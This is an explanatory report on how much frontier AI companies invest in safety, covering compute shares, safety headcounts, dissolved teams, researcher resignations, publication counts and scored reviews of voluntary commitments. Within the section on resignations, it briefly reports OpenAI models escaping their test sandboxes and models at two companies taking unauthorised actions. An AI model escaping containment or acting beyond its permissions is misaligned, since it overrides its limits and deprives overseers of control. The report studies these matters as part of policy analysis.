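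This could lead companies to keep their newest models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to the most dangerous systems. The group would let companies hold back some code, such as any that reveals a model's design, and let safety researchers appeal to outside auditors for further exceptions. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to nonprofit safety organisations. Even so, the group's projections assume that safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending an extra 5 percent of compute on capability research, doubling the effective amount of compute devoted to it.

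Auditing by classification might not be precise enough to check whether a company meets a small minimum. Larsen and Dean argue that extra safeguards could limit the error in a compute disclosure to about 6 percent, even if a company had strong reasons to mislead the auditor. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error could exceed Anthropic's safety allocation. An audit with that much error could confirm reasonably well that a company was meeting a 25 percent minimum, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a company at 3 percent from one at 6 percent.

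The AI Futures plan's 25 percent for safety is part of a large cut to capability research, so it reflects more than a judgement about how much safety research is worth. If research now takes 60 percent of compute and safety takes 6 percent of that, the plan would cut capability research from about 56 percent of all compute to 5 percent, moving 30 percentage points to customers and 21 to safety. The group says the customer minimum alone would slow development, and that it wants both minimums to balance feasibility and safety. Someone who opposed a slowdown could reject the plan and still think safety research deserves much more than 6 percent of research compute.

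The LessWrong user ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, also arrives at 25 percent, by comparing AI with nuclear power. According to the post, nuclear plants often spend 20 to 30 percent of their capital costs on safety, and 25 percent is the midpoint. Companies would have to reach that share when their models scored 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. Linking the share to capability is sensible because safety research would grow as models became more dangerous. But the nuclear figure covers protective equipment as well as procedures, and the closest equivalents in AI are classifiers and monitoring. A fair comparison would add those to Anthropic's 6 percent, which could narrow the gap considerably. The nuclear figure also doesn't show that the best share for AI is similar,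 since engineers understand how reactors fail much better than anyone understands advanced AI.

### A small share of a large and growing sum

Anthropic spends six percent of its research compute budget on safety, which is small for something the company describes as central to its purpose. For every dollar of research compute it spends on safety, it spends almost $16 on other research. The two illustrations for 2026 imply safety compute of $225 million to $460 million a quarter, or 1.3 to 2.7 percent of the company's third-quarter revenue.

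The same spending is large in absolute terms. Even the low case of $0.9 billion a year is more than Z.ai's total spending for a year, estimated by doubling its spending in the first half of 2025. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. If 60 percent of that compute went to research and 6 percent of the research compute went to safety, safety work would receive about $29 billion over the life of the contracts.

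Safety spending could keep growing for some time without any change in priorities. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expects that Anthropic and OpenAI may rapidly increase their share of the world's AI compute over the next few years. It argues that continued growth after that would require an economic transformation. If growth slowed, a company that had relied on it could expand safety research quickly only by shifting resources from other work, a choice it had previously been able to put off.

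It also isn't clear whether safety's share of Anthropic's research compute has been stable, because the July 2026 figure is compatible with a rise, a fall or no change since 2025. If the share was also 6 percent in 2025, safety compute has grown between 3.7 and 7.5 times, in line with research compute. If it was 12 percent, safety compute has grown only half as much, and if it was 3 percent, twice as much.

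The cost of a larger share is easier to estimate. If Anthropic bought enough extra compute to double its safety research, it would pay another $225 million to $460 million a quarter, or 12 to 25 percent of its adjusted operating profit. The company could afford that, with $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, although it has committed to spend several times that sum on compute. It could also double safety research without buying anything, by raising safety's share of its research compute from 6 to 12 percent. All other research would shrink by about 6 percent. The gain might be modest too, since a similar doubling in Gan's model speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth. Anthropic's finances therefore can't explain why the share is 6 percent and not 12. The reason must be how much weight the company gives to a small delay in its capability research, how much useful work its safety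 researchers could do with more chips, or both.

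## Safety staff and published safety research

The benefit a company would get from extra safety compute depends partly on how many staff it has to use the compute. Frontier AI companies rarely disclose that number, so outsiders have estimated it from team pages, job advertisements and the companies' published research.

### What companies disclose

The most direct attempt to count safety staff is a survey in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute asked companies to name the teams that work mainly on technical safety research, describe what each does and give its approximate number of full-time researchers and engineers.

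Five companies answered the survey, but only Z.ai gave a staff number. It reported more than 10 people in a "Safety Center" that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. The institute had asked companies to distinguish this work from longer-term research, such as studying how models work internally. A narrow definition of safety research would therefore exclude the only staff counted in the published table.

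OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects under two leaders. Anthropic named teams for alignment science, interpretability, red teaming and safeguards, while Meta named one team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment and another for AI security. None of the three companies said how many people were on these teams, and the table shows no answer from Google DeepMind. Without headcounts, outsiders can't tell whether a team has five members or a hundred, or check a year later whether it has grown.

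Such lists also go out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, and by July Johannes Heidecke, one of the two leaders OpenAI had named, was leaving. xAI did not answer the survey, and the institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team.

### Headcounts and job postings

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a March Bloomberg column, Olson (2026) estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, puts the count at roughly 373 full-time safety staff, or about 3.4 percent of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

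About 200 of the 373 worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. It would be surprising if OpenAI had more safety staff than those two combined. The count may include people who build product safeguards at OpenAI but exclude them at the other two, and Mentat points out that "safety" is left undefined. The share would be 5.5 percent if Anthropic and Google DeepMind had 200 each, and 2.1 percent if only 60 of OpenAI's 200 did safety research in the narrow sense.

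If 4,000 of the 11,000 employees did research, the same 373 people would be about 9 percent of research staff. The estimate is good evidence that safety staff are a small minority at these companies, but it can't show which company gives safety the highest priority.

Estimates for the whole field have similar weaknesses. One method is to read each organisation's research agenda and recent papers and judge how many full-time people the work would take. This may work for a small nonprofit that lists its staff, but a large company may publish little of its safety work, and its safety teams can grow faster than its published output.

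Vacancies are easier to count than staff. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page links to a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, which Epoch AI last updated on November 25, 2026. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analysed the postings that were open in early March:

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
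|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Part of this that helps customers adopt AI | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Denain and Hutcheson did not report safety roles separately, but their figures give a rough idea of scale. OpenAI had 21 open roles in chip development, or 3 percent of its postings, which implies about 700 open roles in total. About 50 of these would have been in research, and only some of those in safety research. About 120 would have involved helping customers adopt AI.

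These job postings reflect plans to hire and are a poor measure of the staff a company already has. A company that keeps all 100 of its safety researchers may advertise no safety jobs, and one that has just lost half its team may advertise 50. Denain and Hutcheson also note that a single posting can lead to one hire, ten or none.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours' job board has listed 39 open roles at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind under "AI safety, policy & security". But this category is broad and could include roles in lobbying governments or protecting the company's network.

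Some companies were trying to hire safety specialists in 2026. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that OpenAI was offering a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. This salary range allows a rough comparison of spending on safety staff and safety compute. Even if all 170 of the people left over from Olson's count worked at Anthropic and earned $370,000, the middle of the range, their base pay would total about $63 million a year. That is about a quarter of the $246 million in safety compute that the company would have bought in 2025 at a 6 percent share. Stock, bonuses or a broader count of staff could raise the staff cost a great deal.

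### Dissolved teams and lost capacity

When a company closes a safety team, it loses capacity only if the members leave or stop doing safety work. Suppose a company dissolves a team of 20, and five people resign, three move to product development and 12 continue the same research in other teams. The company would have lost eight safety researchers, along with whatever influence the team had as a unit. It would be misleading for critics to say that the company had abolished a 20-person safety team, or for the company to say that it had merely reorganised.

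The best-documented reorganisations took place at OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes them in order, and other reports cover where some of the staff went.

| Team | Change | Staff and work |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, announced in 2023 | Dissolved in May 2024 | Both leaders left; other researchers joined the wider research arm |
| AGI Readiness | Dissolved in October 2024 | The leader left; the chief economist took over part of the work |
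| Mission Alignment | Dissolved in February 2026 after 16 months | Members moved to other teams; the leader became "chief futurist" and had left by August |
| Safety Systems | Placed under a joint head of research and safety in summer 2026 | The leader left; an interim head took over |

OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to its Superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. The company later closed the team and said it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm, Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. This could have preserved much of the work if enough of them had stayed. But in August 2024, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* reported that nearly half of the company's staff working on AGI safety had left. Those departures are much stronger evidence of lost capacity than the team's closure.

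It is less clear what happened to the AGI Readiness team. Its leader, Miles Brundage, said when he left that part of the work would go to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. According to Fortune (2024), he did not specify how the company was redeploying the other staff. A person who studies the economic effects of AI under an economist may do valuable work, but a narrow count of safety staff would no longer include them.

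OpenAI's Mission Alignment team worked to help ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The Verge Today (2026), citing the newsletter Platformer, reported that OpenAI transferred the team's members to other parts of the company. They therefore stayed at OpenAI, at least at first, but outsiders cannot tell how many still do the same work.

Olson's figure of about 200 safety staff dates from after all three closures, so OpenAI evidently still employed safety researchers. It may even have hired more than it lost. Even so, it would have lost experience and perhaps changed its emphasis, since a new specialist in biological risks cannot simply take over a departing colleague's research on controlling advanced AI.

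Some people who leave continue their work elsewhere. Lilian Weng, who led Safety Systems before Heidecke, joined the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. OpenAI hired its new head of preparedness, who oversees work on severe risks, from Anthropic. Such moves shift safety specialists between companies without adding to their number in the industry, so several companies could announce safety appointments in the same year just by hiring one another's staff.

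The 2026 merger raises a different problem, because OpenAI kept the Safety Systems team but changed whom it reports to. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Chen wrote in a memo that this would give safety work a more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics cited by The Next Web think a safety team inside a research department has less power to delay or block a product.

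Both sides could be right. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed did better when they joined projects early, but they still had little authority close to a launch. A merged team might likewise improve a model during training and still be unable to stop its release. Launches that safety staff had delayed would be better evidence of their authority than the company's organisation chart.

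Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that OpenAI had lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics, its chief futurist and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of its safety teams, in quick succession that summer. It also cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning the company's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation. At around the same time, OpenAI learned that some of those models had escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments in which it tests them. The company was also losing commercial executives, including its chief revenue officer, so the departures do not show that it was cutting safety in particular.

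Other companies have created teams or lost staff with less publicity. In its answer to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic links to its 2025 announcement of a safeguards research team. In February 2026, senior safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, warning in a letter that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI around the same week, though the reasons differed.

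### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so his departure did not reduce the number of people doing safety research.

Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

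Coxon did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his view: the work is inadequate for the pressure the companies are under, and private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that it would have to cut corners later.

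Leaving cost Coxon money, which makes his statement more credible. He left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He still held shares in OpenAI, but criticising both companies was unlikely to raise the value of those shares. However, four months is a short time to learn how a company of several thousand people makes decisions, and his main complaint is about what competition will do in the future.

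Two senior Anthropic researchers largely agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

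These replies are unusually good evidence for the explanation in the race models of why a sincere priority might not change behaviour. But Hubinger and Marks were speaking for themselves, and neither disclosed how the company divides its staff or compute. Nolan also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some training to investigate unauthorised actions by their models, although OpenAI said it had begun training a much more powerful model on August 28.

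In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, November 2026), three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic said the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew beyond 5,000 employees. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had tried to make companies compete on safety and remained true to its vision. Growth alone could explain some of the strain, because if the rest of the company has grown faster than its safety teams, a new employee is less likely to work alongside a safety researcher.

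David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is more informative about safety practice, because he had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches. After three and a half years at the company, he wrote in The Atlantic on October 3 that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He wanted the rigour people expect of a nuclear power plant. In a radio interview, he said the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

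He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as arguing that this approach guarantees periodic failures, which are growing as systems become more capable. One of his examples was the breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

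OpenAI published a safety report with each of those launches, as its policies required. If Robinson is right, the reports did not make it careful enough, which makes OpenAI an example of means–ends decoupling. An outsider who only counted reports would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI could answer that it learns about some faults only when people use a system, and that finding them early, while models are weaker, makes later models safer. This argument is reasonable for faults that a company can correct after release, but it is much less reassuring if a single failure could be catastrophic.

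OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers that autumn or shortly before for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Bot Mutiny relays. The dismissals have no reported connection to Robinson's departure. Someone who counted departures from OpenAI's safety staff without looking at the reasons would treat all four as the same kind of evidence.

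Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-related exit or mass statement at frontier companies since 2023. That is a small number among so many employees, but others may share the concern and stay silent because they need the salary or think they can do more good from inside.

Yoshua Bengio disagrees with that last reason, and in October 2026 he called on safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. A reader of *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* went further, arguing that the world would be slightly safer if these companies had no safety teams. In this reader's view, the teams do nothing that could prevent extinction, and they make it harder to persuade governments to shut the companies down.

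The case for staying depends on whether safety staff can change what a company does. If they leave and the company releases the same model without their safeguards, the public is worse off, but their departure could do some good if their presence mainly helps the company recruit, raise money and reassure politicians. Bengio's call also makes future headcounts harder to interpret, because a company's safety staff could shrink even if its managers give safety the same priority as before.

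### Counting what companies publish

Researchers can track companies' safety work over several years through papers and blog posts, without asking the companies for staff numbers. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke collected the titles and dates of everything on OpenAI's and Anthropic's blogs and in Google DeepMind's index of publications. Gemini, a language model, used each title to estimate the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted an item as safety if its safety probability rounded to one, then fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share changed over time.

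| Company | Items | Period | Average per year | Trend in safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 posts | 2016–2025 | 6 | Rising |
| Anthropic | 86 posts | 2021–2025 | 17 | Falling |
| Google DeepMind | 233 papers | From 2023 | 78 | Slightly rising |

The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke, who called it very robust and concluded that the company's reputation for safety rests mostly on its work up to about 2023. Finke thought that people who judged OpenAI and Anthropic only by their recent output might rank them equally.

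The samples are small for such a conclusion. At OpenAI's average of six posts a year, reclassifying one post would change that year's safety share by 17 percentage points. If Anthropic published 17 posts in a year and half were about safety, the 90 percent margin of error would be about 20 points either way. Fitting a curve across several years reduces this problem, but Finke added in the forum version of the post that the companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did.

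A post called "Introducing our new model" might also include months of safety testing, which the classifier couldn't detect from the title. The method loses more information by rounding each post's probability of being about safety to zero or one. If three posts each had a 45 percent chance of being about safety, the best estimate would be that one or two of them were, but Finke's method would count none.

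The biggest objection to the Anthropic result is that the count left out the company's separate alignment blog. If Anthropic published ten safety posts and ten others on its main site, the measured safety share would be 50 percent. Publishing four of those safety posts on the alignment blog instead would lower the share to 37.5 percent, with no change in the research. Finke accepted the criticism and said a second version would have to include the missing posts. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had launched its own alignment blog in December, so a new count of only the main blogs would miss safety work from both companies.

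A growing product business could produce the same decline. If Anthropic had kept all ten safety posts on its main site and added ten about its coding tools, the safety share would have fallen from 50 to 33 percent. Finke acknowledged that the product side of the company may have become more vocal. The falling share would then reflect a change in Anthropic's publicity, without any reduction in safety research.

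The comparison is even harder for Google DeepMind because it does a lot of scientific research unrelated to frontier language models and can publish that work freely, which lowers the safety share. Finke also received reports from safety researchers there that they found it harder to get resources or permission to publish. If so, the index would also undercount safety research.

The most serious problem with all three is that companies publish little of their capability research. If a company has 90 capability projects and 10 safety projects, and publishes 10 of the capability projects and 8 of the safety projects, safety will make up 44 percent of its publications but only 10 percent of its projects. Finke suggested that successful capability research might at least be published after about six months. A reader replied that frontier companies rarely share such work at all.

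Publication counts are therefore a poor way to estimate how much a company invests in safety. They are more useful for finding out what safety work outsiders can read, use and criticise. A trend within one company could also be informative if researchers included all its sites, read more than the titles and knew that its publishing rules had not changed. Finke proposed using research preprints and weighting each by its number of authors, which would at least stop a short blog post from counting as much as a year's work by 30 people.

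### Universities

Universities have less reason than companies to keep capability research secret, so the safety share of their papers should be closer to the safety share of their work. Roytburg and Miller's search for safety terms in conference papers comes closest to measuring the share of papers, and gave 2.8 percent, or 6.3 percent with ethics included. These figures include papers by company researchers, who publish at the same conferences. The search could also miss papers that may matter for safety but don't use the field's terms, such as one on making image recognition more reliable.

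A university's choice of topics also depends on what its researchers can study. Stanford HAI counts 87 notable AI models from industry in 2025 and only one from academia. Developers released 80 of that year's 95 notable models without their training code, and offered 45 through an interface that lets outsiders query the model without having a copy. A university team can test such a model for harmful answers but can't examine its internal workings. Low output on frontier safety may therefore reflect a lack of access or compute rather than interest.

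Some universities have posts or institutions devoted to AI safety. Stuart Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and Robert Trager leads Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. The University of Montreal employs David Krueger, who works on alignment and existential risk, as an assistant professor of "Robust, Reasoning, and Responsible AI".

A professorship is better evidence of a university's priorities than a statement, because someone has to pay for it every year. But if a donor or a government grant pays for it, the post may reflect the funder's priorities more than the university's. A centre's name also doesn't show how many people work there.

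## What scored reviews of company practice find

Some reviewers check whether companies have done what they promised, which counts of staff and papers don't show. They break each promise into items that an outsider can check, decide what evidence would satisfy each item, and score every company on all of them. The results depend heavily on what evidence they accept and how much weight they give each item.

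### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect models from theft, reward outsiders who report faults, label AI-generated images and sound, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. The White House did not set up a system to check whether they did so.

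Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no items, each based on a passage from the commitments. A company earned a point for an item if its own public documents, as of December 31, 2024, showed that it had done what the passage described. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-item pairs. They agreed on 363 (76 percent), and the whole team settled the rest.

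OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. None of the other ten scored above 53 percent, and Apple came last with 13 percent. The average was 53 percent in the full version of the study and 52 percent in the conference abstract published by Wang and colleagues.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
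| Labelling AI-generated images and sound | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting faults | 34% |
| Protection of model weights | 17% or 23% |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The study gives two average scores for the commitment to protect weights because it treats Palantir inconsistently. One average is 17 percent, with 11 companies scoring zero, and both figures count Palantir as a zero. The other, in the detailed tables, is 23 percent, because those tables give Palantir all three points by default on the ground that it doesn't seem to develop frontier models.

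A company that scored zero may still protect its weights. IBM, for example, sells relevant security services to customers but did not clearly disclose whether it used them for its own models. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and details of a security system could help a thief. Stability AI releases the weights of some models, so it has less to protect. Still, for each of the three points, at least one company disclosed enough to earn it, which suggests that others could say more without much danger.

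### From a promise to a score

In one commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but it doesn't explain what that requires. Wang and colleagues passed a company only if it named such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Of the 16 companies, only Google and Inflection passed. Google's trust and safety team carried out ethics reviews before launches, and Inflection's safety team could block malicious users.

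OpenAI failed because the reviewers found a Safety and Security Committee in its documents but no relevant mention of a trust and safety team. The company employed safety researchers at the time, so its score of zero reflects the wording of the promise and what OpenAI published rather than a lack of staff. Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta also failed.

This item comes closer than any other to measuring safety investment, but a company could pass without disclosing a budget or a headcount. In an appendix, the researchers define empowerment as having both resources and authority, but the published reasons for Google's and Inflection's points describe their teams' authority and don't mention resources. If the researchers had applied their definition strictly, perhaps no company would have passed.

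In the same sentence of the commitments, the companies also promise to advance AI safety research, and 12 companies earned that point. Apple earned it by publishing papers on the subject. Every item is worth either zero or one, so a company with hundreds of safety researchers could not have scored higher than Apple on this item.

Some scores depended on fine judgements. Microsoft lost the point awarded for testing all the promised kinds of risk because its testing tool did not cover a model's ability to copy itself. Anthropic earned the point, although the reason given also leaves out self-copying. Anthropic may have deserved it, since another entry in the tables shows that it did evaluate that ability, but a different reviewer could have given both companies the same score on this item.

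Other reviewers have reached harsher conclusions about the same promises. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's "bug bounty", which pays outsiders to find faults, excluded problems with its models. Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's programmes left out important problems such as jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks on this commitment, and Google and Meta half marks. The companies may have improved their programmes between the two reviews. But the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer the promise was so vague that even a bounty excluding many model faults "arguably complies".

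Wang and colleagues gave credit for meeting a minimum standard, even when a company also did something that worked against the promise. Meta earned a point on child protection for partnering with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The average score of 53 percent is therefore a fairly generous estimate of how much companies had publicly shown they were doing.

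Some companies also earned points for promises that hardly applied to them. Eight companies whose main models produced no images or sound, including Anthropic and IBM, received all four points for labelling such content. Apple, whose models did produce images, received none. Defaults of this kind accounted for 36 of the 256 points awarded in the study. Removing them, along with the items they belong to, lowers the average score to just under 50 percent. The effect on a single company can be larger, as with IBM, which would score 46 percent instead of 53 without its four default points.

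A company could also lose points for a model that its promise did not cover. The version signed in July 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any released by then, but the researchers scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, regardless of how powerful it was. They recommend that future commitments specify which companies each promise applies to and what evidence would show that a company had kept it.

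### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses letter grades, which let reviewers distinguish a token effort from a serious one. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. It uses evidence up to June 3, 2026, from a company survey, company documents, tests of the models and news reports.

Seven outside reviewers read the evidence. They include Stuart Russell, Robert Trager, David Krueger and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded companies only in their own areas of expertise. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score, where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F. The table below gives the overall results and the grades for three of the areas.

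| Company | Score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
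| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

One passage of the institute's report gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but OpenAI's score is just below the 2.3 that a C+ requires. Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, Meta's grade has risen, while the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen. Small changes are hard to interpret because the institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, one on serious incidents and one on military use.

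The results were worst for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. No company got more than a D+, and six failed. The reviewers thought even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy". Those three got higher grades for their own research and their support for outside researchers. All nine companies did better on information sharing than on existential safety.

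The companies described their preparation more favourably. When the survey asked whether they had a plan to keep artificial general intelligence safe and controllable, OpenAI and Meta said they had published one, and Anthropic and Z.ai said they had internal plans. Z.ai said it had not published its plan because the field was changing fast and many uncertainties remained. Reviewers gave two of these four companies a D+ and failed the other two.

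Some of this gap comes from disagreement over what would be good enough. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another criticised reliance on interpretability because finding a problem inside a model does not prevent it, so a company could do excellent interpretability research and still get a low grade from that reviewer. Nobody has shown what an adequate plan would contain, so grades for existential safety depend more on opinion than grades for publishing a whistleblowing policy do.

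The Future of Life Institute concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It bases this on Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, whose leaders made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. This is a judgement about three companies, and the institute did not test statistically whether promises predict practice.

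Other evidence in the index does support the conclusion, however. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed their bans on military use of their AI. They also weakened their pause commitments. By 2026, several of their policies no longer matched what they had promised in 2023.

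### Weights and advocacy

Reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator within an area. Suppose a company deserves an A for its published documents and a D for its handling of incidents. A reviewer who gives the documents 80 percent of the weight would award 3.4 points, about a B+, while one who gives them 20 percent would award 1.6, about a D+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

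The six areas count equally in the overall score, although some readers may think existential safety matters far more than the others. If it counted for half of the total, Anthropic's score would fall from 2.66 to about 2.2, but the top four companies would stay in the same order.

The Future of Life Institute is also an advocacy organisation, and companies get credit on one of its indicators for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A company that is careful in practice could lose credit because it opposes the ban. On another indicator, companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey.

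These are only two of 37 indicators, and reviewers could give them little weight, so they can't explain the large gap between Anthropic and Mistral. The institute's choice of areas probably matters more. An organisation mainly concerned with bias or privacy might have left out existential safety, which would have raised every company's overall score.

### The Seoul commitments and companies' own accounts

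In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. A central promise was to publish a safety framework, a document explaining which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

The AI Safety Index covers seven of the 16 signatories. Two years after the summit, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but Mistral and Z.ai had not. The share of all signatories that kept the promise may be higher or lower than five in seven, because the other nine include companies as different as Amazon and Naver. The promise may also not be the main reason for the recent frameworks. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies were publishing and updating them as legal deadlines approached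 in the United States and the European Union.

Publishing a framework is also the easiest part of the promise to keep. Reviewers found that frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds, so it is unclear what evidence would oblige a company to act. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the internal group that advises them on safety. xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, so reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". If reviewers had checked only whether a framework existed, xAI and Anthropic would have received the same score.

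The institute also asked companies how much of their frameworks they had put into practice:

| Company | Company's own answer | Reviewers' grade for its framework |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Published and fully implemented | C |
| Anthropic | Published and substantially implemented | B- |
| Meta | Published and substantially implemented | C- |
| OpenAI | Published, implementation in progress | C+ |
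| Z.ai | None published | D- |

Google DeepMind reported the most progress but received a lower grade than Anthropic and OpenAI. Both the self-report and the grade could be accurate, because companies reported how much of their own framework they had carried out, while reviewers mainly judged how good the framework was. A company that keeps all ten of its easy promises can truthfully report full implementation, while one that keeps 20 of 30 demanding promises has implemented less of its framework but may be much safer. Reviewers criticised Google DeepMind for having no clear decision-maker on frontier safety and no audit, but the company could fully implement its framework without an audit if the framework doesn't require one.

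The answers are also hard to check. The survey form asked companies that chose "substantially implemented" to list what was missing and when they expected to finish, but the published answers from Anthropic and Meta contain no such list. Google DeepMind qualified its answer by saying it had implemented everything its policy required for the risks it had detected.

A multiple-choice answer can make a company's documentation look more complete than it is. When the survey asked whether companies had released the same version of a model that they had tested, Google DeepMind answered that it had made changes and described them in the model's documentation. It then explained that the summary for its latest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, left out the changes, which it called very minor. It pointed instead to a fuller report on the previous model, which it considered its last new flagship.

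### How secrecy and openness affect scores

A reviewer who finds no information about a practice can score it as zero or leave it out. Wang and colleagues scored it as zero, so a company that protected its model weights well without disclosing it scored no higher on that practice than one that left them exposed. The Future of Life Institute left investment in protecting weights out of its index because companies rarely disclose it. This avoids penalizing secrecy, but it also means a company loses no points if its weights are easy to steal.

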